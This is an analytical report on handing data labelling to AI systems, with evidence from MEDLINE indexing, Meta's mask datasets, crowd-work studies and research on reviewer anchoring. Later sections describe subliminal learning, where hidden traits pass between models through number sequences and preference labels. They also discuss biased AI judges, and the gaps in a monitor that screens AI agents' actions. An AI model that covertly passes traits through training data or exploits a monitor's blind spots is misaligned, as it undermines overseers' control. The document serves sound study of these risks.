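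How far people follow the model seems to depend on whether they can prove it wrong. The workers who checked emissions could find the right cell in the table and see that a digit was different, but nobody could check the label "Basing decisions on data" that way. Reviewers need a reason to reject a plausible label, and they rarely have one when several answers are acceptable. The video experiment doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since "abnormal" is a very subjective label and people still reversed the model's choice between normal and abnormal 32% of the time. The quality of that model's suggestions may explain the difference.

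Expertise helps people recognise a bad label, but none of these experiments compared experts with non-experts on the same task. The clinicians had the knowledge that the emissions workers lacked but still took less initiative when the form was already filled in, so hiring specialists may not solve the problem.

None of the experiments shows what happens when errors are rare, which is when a project would most like to trust its reviewers. The models in the IBM study were wrong on 41% and 56% of messages, and 57% of the scored emissions figures were wrong, so reviewers in those studies met an error every two or three items. If a model is wrong on 2% of messages, a reviewer who spends 18 seconds on each will see one error every 15 minutes on average.

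People would probably be less alert under those conditions, because they check a system less when they trust it, and a long run of correct labels is a good reason to trust a model. The IBM results are consistent with this. Workers accepted more than twice the share of wrong labels from the more accurate model, although the difficulty of the messages may explain part of the difference. The acceptance rates from these experiments are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a project with an accurate model.

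### When following the model makes labels better

Anchoring improves the labels when it pulls reviewers towards the right answer. The obvious objection to these experiments is that reviewers should follow the model more if it labels better than they do.

A model can help a reviewer even if it is less accurate than the reviewer. In the IBM study, people who got 72% right on their own did better with help from a model that was right 44% of the time. Some of that benefit must have come from the shortlist of five, but a single suggestion can also help, depending on how strongly people react to right and wrong ones. Suppose a right suggestion raises a person's chance of choosing the right label from 72% to 90%, and a wrong one lowers it to 42%. The gain is 18 points and the loss is 30, so the suggestions improve the labels overall if the model is right more than 62.5% of the time. With a model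 that is right on 85% of messages, the person's accuracy would rise from 72% to about 83%.

Research on human raters gives some support for this. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that seeing earlier scores isn't always harmful to people and can improve calibration when individual ratings are noisy. Labelling the themes in the New York conversations was a noisy task of this kind, so some of the agreement that GPT-4 produced there may have been a real improvement.

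The argument depends on evidence that the model is right more often than the break-even point. That evidence can't come from labels the model has influenced, because the more the model pulls people towards its reading of a conversation, the more accurate it will look when compared with their labels. Such evidence may not exist for subjective labels.

Following a good model also makes the reviewer less useful. In the example with the 85% model, the person ends up at 83%, slightly below the model alone, so delegating the whole job would produce better labels faster. The only reason to keep the reviewer would be that she can catch errors the model can't, and anchoring makes her worse at that.

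A project can get some of the benefit without the anchoring by showing annotators the model's answer only after they have made their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels what a sentence reveals about the speaker, used this order. The model still found examples the annotators had overlooked, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which belonged under the label for vegetarians. The drawback is that a person has to label every item before the model can help.

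## Records of labelling pipelines that handed work over step by step

A few organisations have published accounts of handing labelling over to software across several years. These accounts cover far longer periods than the experiments, but the organisation that decided to automate usually also wrote the account and scored the labels. A team that tried automation and went back to labelling by hand has little reason to publish, so the known cases probably make delegation look safer than it is.

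### Twenty years of medical indexing

The US National Library of Medicine runs MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles that people search through the PubMed website. Every article gets labels from a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings, so someone who searches for the heading "Myocardial Infarction" can find an article that uses only the term "heart attack". Trained indexers used to read each article and choose its headings. Software now chooses them, and people review some of the results.

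The library's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2021) describes most of the steps. The journal counts come from *Filtering failure* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2025) and *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Suggested headings | Chose the headings for every article |
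| 2011 | Assigned headings first in 14 journals (51 by 2015) | Reviewed the results |
| 2019 | Indexed eight journals in a trial of full automation | Scanned the records at first |
| 2021 | Indexed 40% of journals | Narrowed the review to chosen topics, such as genes and proteins |
| April 2022 | Indexed all journals | Reviewed chosen topics |
| April 2024 | Indexed all journals with a new neural network | Reviewed about a third of articles |

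Since 2024, then, the library has delegated about two thirds of its articles, because nobody reviews their headings.

Before 2011, indexers could ignore the software, and at first they mostly did. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson, 2025) cites figures from Mork and colleagues showing that indexers' use of the suggestions rose from 16% in 2002 to 62% in 2014. The precision of the suggestions (the share that were right) also rose, from 30% in 2007 to between 60% and 64% in 2014.

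That looks like well-judged reliance, but the two trends are hard to separate because the library normally scores its software against indexers' choices, which the suggestions may have influenced. According to Giustini and colleagues, less experienced indexers appeared to rely heavily on the software by 2007, while some experienced ones ignored it. Lee and Moray's work on self-confidence would predict this difference.

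### Why the library let go

The library automated the rest because it had too many articles to index by hand. The National Library of Medicine (2024) said in a public briefing that the backlog peaked at over 850,000 articles and that articles usually waited one to three months for headings. Automation cleared the backlog, cut the wait to a day and reduced costs. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, cite an estimate of $10 an article for human indexing, which would come to nearly $13 million for the 1.28 million articles indexed in 2023.

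The software did not yet match the indexers. On a test set of about 32,000 articles, 74% of the headings it assigned were ones that people had also chosen, but it found only 49% of the headings people had chosen. The library had tuned it to miss headings rather than assign wrong ones. Two indexers often choose different headings for the same article, so 100% was never a sensible target. The library's briefing did not include how often two indexers agree, which is needed to judge the 49%.

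There is still a good argument for the handover. An article in the backlog had no headings, so having half the headings is an improvement for a doctor searching that week. The handover is less useful to someone who searches five years later, when an indexer might have given the article a full set.

MTIX, the neural network that took over in April 2024, was trained on millions of articles published between 2007 and 2022. In *MTIX* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2024), the library reports that F1 rose from 58% to 74%. Nearly all of the gain came from finding more of the headings that indexers chose (72%, up from 49%), while precision barely changed.

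These scores could be too high because the indexers who made the test labels had been looking at software suggestions since 2002. The size of the effect is unclear. MTIX works quite differently from that software, but it learned from labels that indexers chose after seeing its suggestions.

The library also had indexers review MTIX's disagreements with the original headings on 185 recent articles. They judged nearly two thirds of its extra headings to be as good as the original ones or better, and only 12% to be plainly wrong. But they found that nearly two thirds of the headings it had left out were real omissions. Counting the good alternatives as correct raised precision from 72% to 88%, but raised recall (the share of the right headings that MTIX found) only from 67% to 69%.

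MTIX's headings are mostly right but incomplete. The check can't measure how incomplete, because it covered only disagreements between the software and the first indexer and would have missed any topic both overlooked. The indexers also knew which headings came from the software, and they worked for the organisation that built it.

### What outside librarians found

Since 2018, each finished record has included a note on whether its headings came from people, software, or software with human review, so outsiders can check the library's work.

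In a rare blind audit of a working pipeline, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues examined 711 health articles that the older software had indexed in early 2023 without review. Librarians wrote down each article's main concepts before seeing its headings. In 43% of the articles, the headings left out a significant concept. An article about an educational video on chronic urticaria had no heading for education but had one for copper, probably because the article abbreviated the disease as "CU".

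Human indexers would also have left something out, but the librarians did not audit any human-indexed articles in the same way, so nobody can say how many of these omissions are due to automation.

Askin and colleagues could compare all three kinds of indexing in articles from 2021 and 2022, because the library automated its journals in stages. The researchers studied a filter used to remove animal studies from searches for evidence on a medical question. It drops any article that has an animal heading but lacks the heading "Humans". A human trial with the wrong headings is therefore removed from the results without the searcher knowing.

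Among the articles that the filter dropped, 4.2% of those indexed by software were actually human studies, compared with 2.2% of those indexed by people. The relative gap was much wider for randomised trials on patients, with 67 out of 4,865 software-indexed articles lost against five out of 2,517 human-indexed ones. At the human indexers' rate, the filter would have lost about ten of the software-indexed trials instead of 67. Some of the lost studies had only mentioned earlier work on animals, and a few used phrases such as "click a mouse".

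Where people had reviewed the software's headings, the filter wrongly dropped about as few human studies as it did with purely human indexing (2.3%). This is encouraging for selective review, but the library did not choose the reviewed articles at random, so the groups may have differed in subject. Askin and colleagues also overstate the risk when they warn that the filter could remove one human study for every 100 software-indexed records in a search, because their percentages cover only the articles the filter dropped, not all the articles a search finds.

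In *Still a filtering failure?*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026) repeated the test on MTIX and found that only 25 of 2,285 dropped articles (1.1%) were human studies, half the rate for human indexers in the earlier sample. The difference is too large to be chance, although the articles come from different years. The software now seems to do better than people on this one label.

The library has corrected some of the older software's mistakes, but others remain years later, and hundreds of published evidence reviews used the filter in the meantime. Nobody knows whether the missing studies would have changed their findings. Askin and colleagues also cite a study of articles about intersex people, which found about 100 records that should have had the heading "Intersex Persons". None of the records the older software had indexed had it. A failure like that hardly changes an average score over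 millions of articles.

Wilson looked at wrong headings instead of missing ones. Of 1,705 articles that software had filed under the apple tree genus, 135 (7.9%) were about something else, such as "bad apples", Apple the company or, in one case, Isaac Newton. MTIX had indexed 82 of the 1,705 articles and made none of these mistakes. With so few articles, its true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%. (Giustini and colleagues attribute all 135 errors to MTIX in their review, which is wrong.)

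It is still unknown whether MTIX also overlooks fewer main concepts. In *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) announced a repeat of the blind audit in June 2026 but had no results yet.

### What the remaining reviewers do

The library chooses articles for review mainly by how much their topics matter to searchers, so reviewers see clinical trials and papers about genes. A confidence threshold would instead send them articles with low-confidence labels. The library's method protects the quality of the most popular searches but leaves unusual topics to the software.

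Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026), in *Characterizing curation*, tracked 25,439 records newly added to PubMed. Reviewers went over the software's headings on 1,084 of them and changed 23% of those records. Another 110 switched from automated to human indexing, and the headings changed on every one. (The 25,439 include articles that the library never indexes, so these figures don't contradict the library's "one third".)

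The headings on the other 77% may have been fine, but according to a 2025 mailing-list message that Askin and colleagues quote, reviewers are told to leave terms in place "unless they are sure they are wrong", and they generally don't add missing headings outside a narrow set. Those instructions are poorly suited to software whose main fault is leaving headings out. The clinicians who reviewed pre-filled medical notes also missed omissions, even without such instructions.

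The handover also cut off the supply of human labels. When the library adds a new heading to its vocabulary, MTIX needs many examples of articles with and without it, but these don't exist because indexers no longer label large numbers of articles. For new headings, the library instead used word matching, much as its older software did, and in 2024 it planned to test ways of generating examples, possibly with other AI. Auditors also lack recent human labels, so Askin and colleagues had to compare articles indexed in 2024 with human indexing from 2021 and 2022.

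### A billion masks

Meta handed over a different kind of labelling, drawing image masks, much faster. A mask marks exactly which pixels belong to an object, and drawing one by hand is slow. *Segment Anything* (Kirillov et al., 2023) describes how Meta built a dataset of 1.1 billion masks in three stages, retraining its model on the new masks as it went.

| Stage | Division of work | Masks | Human time per mask |
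|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Annotators clicked on an object, the model drew the mask and the annotators corrected it | 4.3 million in 120,000 images | Fell from 34 to 14 seconds |
| Semi-automatic | The model filled in the masks it was confident about and annotators added other objects | 5.9 million more in 180,000 images | 34 seconds for each mask they added |
| Fully automatic | The model drew every mask | 1.1 billion in 11 million images | None |

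People helped make less than 1% of the masks. The time they spent per mask rose again in the middle stage because the model had already labelled the easy objects, leaving the harder ones to the annotators. On its own, that increase could be misread as a sign that the annotators were getting slower.

To check the automatic masks, the researchers had professional annotators improve every mask in 500 random images, about 50,000 in total. In 94% of cases, the original and improved masks overlapped by more than 90% (the area they shared, divided by the area they covered together). That compares well with the usual overlap between two people's masks. But the annotators started from the model's masks, so they could have left some errors in place because of anchoring. The check also didn't cover objects that had no mask.

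Meta's researchers decided to hand the work over to the model and also ran the check. Since they released the images and masks, an outside team could draw masks from scratch for a random sample of images and measure what the model had missed. No group of annotators labelled comparable images by hand throughout the project, so it provides no direct comparison with fully manual labelling.

With *SAM 3* (2025), Meta delegated part of the checking as well. The model finds every object in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". At first, people checked whether each proposed mask was good and whether the masks together covered every matching object. The second check addressed the gap in the 2023 check. The researchers then trained language models on these judgements to do both checks, so people could focus on the hardest cases, which roughly doubled the pace. The phase with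 human checkers produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, and the phase with AI checkers added 122 million.

The researchers reported that the AI checkers were nearly as accurate as people. But a checker trained on human judgements will probably miss the same kinds of error that the human checkers missed, in this case across 122 million pairs.

### Professional annotators in production

The histories of these datasets lack control groups. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) ran three studies on Meta's internal labelling platform, two of which compared annotators who had a model's help with those who did not.

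In one study, 46 professional annotators answered eight yes-or-no questions about each comment on social media posts, such as whether it was funny or civil. Half of them worked with a model that had already ticked its predicted answers. Over 1,187 comments, this help cut labelling time by 12%, about three seconds a comment, and accuracy was almost unchanged (96.3% without help and 96.5% with it).

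Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because few comments are funny or informative. Annotators with help found 67% of the comments that asked a meaningful question, compared with 46% without it. But when they labelled a comment informative, they were right only 40% of the time, compared with 63% without help. Both labels were rare enough that chance could have greatly affected these figures.

Annotators also spent longer on comments where they disagreed with the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that professionals weigh suggestions critically, whereas crowd workers often rush. This result doesn't show that, because ambiguous comments would cause both delay and disagreement, and the study included no crowd workers. One aim of the study was to measure over-reliance, but the paper doesn't report the share of the model's wrong answers that annotators left ticked.

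In another study, 20 annotators wrote answers to 714 questions about images, and half of the annotators could ask a model for a draft. Those who had drafts took 23% longer, even though the drafts were meant to save time, and their answers were 39% longer. Auditors who compared the answers without knowing their source found almost no overall difference in honesty (factual accuracy).

The assisted answers had a serious honesty problem that the average does not show. On questions about what was happening in a scene, the auditors judged the unassisted answer more honest 47% of the time and the assisted one 13%. On questions about identifying objects, the figures were 30% and 7%. Annotators had copied details that the model had made up, although they had been trained not to paste its text. Each kind had only 40 to 44 questions, but the gap is wide. Meta used annotations from this task to train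 Llama 3, the family of models that had supplied the drafts.

The remaining study tested whether a language model could take over quality control. The model graded annotators' answers as "Good", "Minimum" or "Insufficient" on four criteria, and 17 researchers said whether they agreed. They agreed with all four grades on 80% of 397 answers.

A judge that graded every answer "Good" would have agreed with the researchers about as often as the model did. The researchers graded about 81% of answers "Good" for completeness, and the model agreed with them on 83%. On the other three criteria, they graded between 91% and 96% of answers "Good", and the model agreed with them on between 89% and 92%. The researchers could also see the model's grades before giving their own. Overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that the model can find bad answers, which is the purpose of quality control. Many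 of the researchers complained that the model was too harsh, although it gave "Good" more often than they did.

### When the annotator delegates in secret

In all these cases, the organisation that owned the data chose to hand over the work. Crowd workers can also hand it over themselves by pasting the task into a chatbot and submitting the answer as their own.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see whether text had been typed or pasted, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, they estimated about 30% when the instructions didn't mention AI. The share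 fell by about half when they asked workers not to use it and made copying and pasting harder.

Both estimates describe the chatbots and crowd workers of 2023, so they are a poor guide to how common secret delegation is now. They also come from a writing task, where using a chatbot is more tempting than in labelling because it saves minutes of work rather than a single click. But a secretly delegated label is harder to detect, because "Network Complaints" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it.

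The dataset's owner can't weigh the evidence for this kind of handover because they don't know it has happened. They can't easily measure the loss afterwards either, since workers who consult the same model tend to agree with each other. If the blind auditors also consult a model, the audit compares one model's labels with another's.

### Less work, and harder work

The shift from easy to hard items also affects the people who do the labelling. In August 2026, The Conversation published findings from interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. All ten said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. The sample was small, and the researcher was still doing fieldwork. Competition could also explain some of the decline in work, since the same article describes more professionals moving into data labelling.

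The account fits Meta's figures for masks. When the model labelled the easy objects, the human time per mask rose from 14 seconds to 34. On a platform that pays a fixed sum per mask, the same change would cut annotators' hourly earnings by nearly 60%.

Delegating checks to AI also affects pay. Chinese platforms often pay only for work that passes assessment, so workers can lose the money for a label that an AI wrongly rejects. The workers often didn't know whether a person or an AI was assessing their labels, and they had little right to appeal.

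Companies want to keep experienced annotators, who work faster and need no training, but according to the article many leave because the pay is poor. The items that models can't handle would then increasingly go to newcomers.

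## Measured effects of delegated labels on research, models and safety

The harm from wrong labels depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are. A tired person may mislabel one complaint and get the next one right, but a model applies the same learned patterns to every message. If it labels "my phone has gone" as a question about coverage, it will probably do so whenever a customer uses those words. Its errors repeat across similar items and across every dataset it labels. They also tend to be more common on rare or unusual items, because the model saw few of those in training.

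Scattered errors do less damage than repeated ones, which don't average out however many items the dataset contains. If annotators miss a random fifth of the complaints, the count is too low by about the same proportion everywhere, so a comparison between two regions is still roughly right. If those labels are used to train a model, four out of five complaints of every kind in its training data are still labelled correctly.

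### A hazard that the test can't see

Suppose the telephone company wants a classifier that finds reports of dangerous batteries, and 500 of its 100,000 messages contain such a report. A language model labels all the messages but misses the 50 reports that describe a phone as "bulging" without mentioning heat or smoke. The company trains the classifier on 80,000 of the labelled messages and tests it on the other 20,000.

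The test set contains 100 real hazard reports, and the model labelled 90 of them as hazards. The classifier has learned to ignore bulging phones, so it flags only those 90. It finds 90% of the hazards but scores 100%, because the ten it misses are labelled harmless.

The test even penalises improvement, because a classifier that flagged all 100 reports would appear to raise ten false alarms.

If people had labelled the messages and missed a random tenth of the hazards, the classifier would have learned from most of the messages about bulging phones and could have found nearly all 100 reports. The test would have shown about ten false alarms, and anyone who read them would have noticed the labelling errors.

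An ordinary audit would probably miss the 50 wrong labels. They make up 0.05% of the dataset, so a random sample of 300 messages has only a 14% chance of containing any. Someone reading the messages labelled harmless would find a missed hazard about once every 2,000 messages, or once every ten hours at 18 seconds a message.

Reviewers who see a model's labels before choosing their own can cause a milder form of the same inflation, as Schroeder and colleagues measured with the New York conversations.

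### False findings in research

Repeated errors can also create false differences between groups. Suppose a model labels 2,000 messages from city customers and 2,000 from rural ones, and 20% of each group are complaints. If it misses 10% of the city complaints and 30% of the rural ones, perhaps because rural customers word them differently, the measured complaint rates will be 18% and 14%. That difference would be highly significant in a standard test (p below 0.001). With 200 messages in each group, the same error rates would give a p-value of about 0.3, so labelling more messages makes the false finding look more certain.

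*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's labels change a study's conclusion. The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets, on subjects such as hate speech, misinformation and political ideology. Eighteen language models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven versions of the instructions for each task.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

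| Source of labels | Found a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is not quite the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that a model got wrong, although the abstract presents it that way.

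Systematic errors affect conclusions differently from random noise. The random labels hid nearly every real difference but seldom produced a false one, whereas GPT-4o's labels produced false differences more than three times as often. On several tasks, the models' labels also led to more wrong conclusions than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors.

High accuracy did not prevent wrong conclusions. On one essay-labelling task, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 but still had a 50% risk of producing a wrong conclusion. The risk varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the true figure.

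Baumann and colleagues report that accuracy accounts for 8% of the explained variation in risk and prompt style for less than 1%. These are shares of only 15% of the total variation, which is all the analysis explained. They acknowledge that a better prompt may also reduce risk by raising accuracy, which the analysis counted separately.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. At least one combination reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. This is partly because 18 models with at least five prompts each allow 90 or more attempts. Readers of the published study might see only the combination that gave the desired result.

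These rates could be too high for current research. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may label better. Some hypotheses also had p-values so close to the usual significance cut-off of 0.05 that a few changed labels could move them across it. A second team of human annotators would presumably have reversed some of those conclusions too, but Baumann and colleagues did not measure how many. The rates could also be too low, because they removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the ones models find hardest.

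The same researchers reviewed 93 papers that tested language models as annotators or gave advice on using them. Eighty-five recommended the practice, at least under certain conditions, but 48 of those disregarded validation. Researchers who follow the advice of those 48 would delegate labelling without knowing whether the model is accurate enough to justify it.

### Models that learn from their own labels

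In pseudo-labelling, a model labels new items, usually keeps only the labels it is confident about, and then trains on them as though they were correct. Each round can strengthen the model's existing errors. Machine-learning researchers call this problem confirmation bias, by analogy with the human tendency.

Whether retraining helps depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose a model labels ten groups of 100 similar messages. It gets 70 right in each of nine groups, but only 30 in the group about bulging phones. If retraining leads it to give every message in a group that group's most common label, its overall accuracy rises from 66% to 90%, but its accuracy on bulging phones falls from 30% to zero. Real training is less tidy, but anyone who checked only the average would see an improvement and might retrain the model again. A confidence threshold would give little protection, because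 the model would probably have become more confident in the wrong label.

Fresh human labels can stop this if they cover the items that the model gets wrong. In the example, the bulging-phone group has 70 wrong labels and 30 right ones, so 41 new, correctly labelled messages would put the right labels in the majority, if each counted as much as one of the model's. If a tenth of all messages are about bulging phones, people would find 41 by labelling about 410 at random. If only one message in 2,000 is, as in the earlier example, they would have to label about 82,000. Active learning may also miss these messages, since it selects items the model is unsure about. Someone would have to search for them and then label them without seeing the model's labels.

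Desmond and colleagues compared two models, and the stronger one did better because it had 200 more human labels. This small comparison measures the effect of extra labels, but it doesn't show what happens over repeated rounds of retraining.

Subjective tasks may need more human labels. Schroeder and colleagues cite 2023 research by Li and colleagues, who found that models trained on machine-generated examples performed worse on more subjective tasks.

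### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data generated by a model can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often named the same animal when asked for its favourite.

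Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's weights. They saw no transfer when they trained all the weights or when they used the model Llama 3.1.

Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1% under a prompt that called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

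Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim that LoRA is the cause. They varied the size of the LoRA add-on and tuned the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) separately for each size. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights could also transfer the trait, but it took orders of magnitude more data than a very small add-on did. Repeating the same examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

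Feng and colleagues reported each student's result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% shows how large the effect can be rather than what a typical project should expect. The results are still a concern for anyone who trains on a model's output, because small add-ons and large datasets are both common.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images. Preferences for animals and faces passed from teacher to student through numbers from an unrelated visual task, although the strength of the transfer varied with the preference, the model and how it generated the numbers.

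### When the model supplies preferences

In all of those experiments, the teacher wrote the training data. A labelling model only chooses between options, so it has less room to pass on a hidden trait. The closest evidence comes from preference labels, which developers use to train chatbots. A rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the chatbot learns to produce responses like the chosen one. Language models now do some of this rating because they are much cheaper and faster than people.

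*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists known faults of these AI judges. For example, the position or length of a response can affect their judgements, and they can favour responses that resemble their own training data. A chatbot trained on such a judge's labels could learn to write longer answers. If the same judge then scored the chatbot, the score would rise even if the answers had not improved, much as the battery classifier scored 100%.

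The researchers also tested whether a judge's choices can pass on an unrelated trait. The judge and student were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model. The student had no special instructions and wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers calculated how much more likely each sequence became when they told the judge to love a certain animal. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

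They trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, using a method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. They then asked both students about their favourite animal in 50 ways. The student with the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability on 82% of the questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, the last of which is close to chance.

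This method used the judge's internal probabilities, whereas an ordinary AI judge reads two responses and names the better one. When the researchers tried an ordinary judge biased only by its instructions, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues interpret this as resistance to transfer. But 0% means that the student trained on the reversed labels favoured cats more on every question, so the labels may still have changed the students in an unpredictable way. The result could also be chance variation between two training runs.

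A judge already trained to prefer the animal passed the preference on for lions (84%) but not for cats (2%). The result for pandas was unclear (62%).

The researchers also repeated the process with the trained students, as a small test of a retraining loop. In the second round, the effect grew for all three animals when training used only the preferred responses, but shrank for all three when it used both preferred and rejected responses, a result the abstract leaves out.

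Feng and colleagues tested a different way for a model to influence preference data. They used a model to score response pairs from an existing dataset by how far a biasing instruction moved the model towards the preferred response, then trained student models on the highest-scoring pairs. In some settings the students acquired the bias, although the first model had only chosen which pairs to keep. A confidence threshold also lets a model influence which labels enter a dataset, but it selects them by the model's certainty.

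None of these experiments trained a student on ordinary category labels such as "Network Complaints", so the idea that hidden traits could spread through such labels is an inference. In principle, the labels could carry as much information as the preferences did, because choosing the best and worst of five sequences allows 20 combinations and the telephone company's list has 21 labels. But a message usually has a right label, so a model that labels accurately has little freedom to encode anything else, which makes the inference weaker for accurate models.

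### AI ratings of AI work

Labels from models are also used to measure what AI systems do. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform, and stated that it used its own models to make the ratings.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that draws on Slack messages and other internal records, and uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

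The 26% depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between collaborating and leading. If the rater marked one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 19%. Unless Claude did very little AL3 work in February, a constant error rate could not explain much of the rise, because it would have raised February's figure too. A change in the rating model or in the records could explain much of it. For instance, if staff had Claude write more of their progress notes, the records might show more of Claude's work even if its share of the work had not grown.

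Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A blind audit of the same records could estimate the error.

Anthropic also uses automatic labels to supervise the roughly 30,000 AI agents that work on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those (one in 2,000) reach a person.

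These figures are counts of alarms, but safety depends more on the harmful actions that don't raise one. If a person checked 300 random unblocked decisions and found nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten million harmful decisions a month. Showing that the rate was below one in 47,000 would take about 141,000 checks with no errors found.

### From a wrong label to an injury

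To trace an injury to a delegated label, an investigator would have to show that the label was wrong, that a system learned from it, that the right label would have changed what the system did, and that the system's behaviour caused the injury. Researchers have measured wrong labels many times, and the preference experiments show that changing the labels can change a model's behaviour in a laboratory, but the later steps are much harder to establish.

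In medicine, the best measured case is the search filter that wrongly removed some software-indexed clinical trials, but harm to patients remains an inference.

Baumann and colleagues show that models' labels for hate speech and misinformation can lead to false research conclusions. They did not measure how many harmful posts a platform moderating with these labels would leave up, or how many harmless ones it would remove.

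The argument about the bulging phones also applies to driving. If a labelling model misses pedestrians in an unusual pose, a car's vision system trained on its labels might learn to miss them too, and still pass a test labelled by the same model. This is an inference from how systematic errors behave, and it doesn't show how often they cause accidents.

A company could test whether automatic labels caused a failure by correcting the suspect labels, retraining the system and checking whether the failure disappears. It would need a record of which labels came from a model. Without one, investigators could find it hard to trace a failure to automatic labelling even when that was the cause.

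### Human labels as the alternative

Delegation does harm only if its results are worse than what people would have produced, and human labels are often poor. The unaided workers in the IBM study got 28% of the messages wrong. Schroeder and colleagues used four questions to check whether their workers understood the New York task. They chose the questions that people had agreed on most in a trial run, but even on these, one or two of the 15 people in the trial had disagreed with the rest.

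People can also make systematic errors. If the labelling guidelines put bulging phones under "Device Upgrade Eligibility", a hundred annotators following them will make the same mistake as the model. Delegation can reduce some kinds of error. In medical indexing, the search filter missed a smaller share of human studies with the new software's headings than it had with human indexers' headings.

Delegating easy items also gives experts more time for hard ones. Reviewing 10,000 messages at 18 seconds each takes 50 hours. If a model labels 9,000 routine messages alone, experts can spend three minutes on each of the other 1,000 in the same time. That should improve the labels on messages where the model has low confidence. It would not help with the messages about bulging phones, because the model labels them harmless with high confidence and no expert would check them.

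## Tests of ways to keep human checking effective

Reviewers often accept wrong labels, and experts can't correct errors in labels they are never shown. Some safeguards help people judge the labels they see, and others estimate how many of the unseen labels are wrong.

### Deciding before the model's answer appears

The most direct way to protect against anchoring is to have people choose a label before they see the model's. Psychologists call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

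Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 crowd workers, who looked at pictures of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but it failed to recognise the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In one design, workers answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. Comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

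When workers saw a wrong AI suggestion immediately, they removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing design, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI were right on 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

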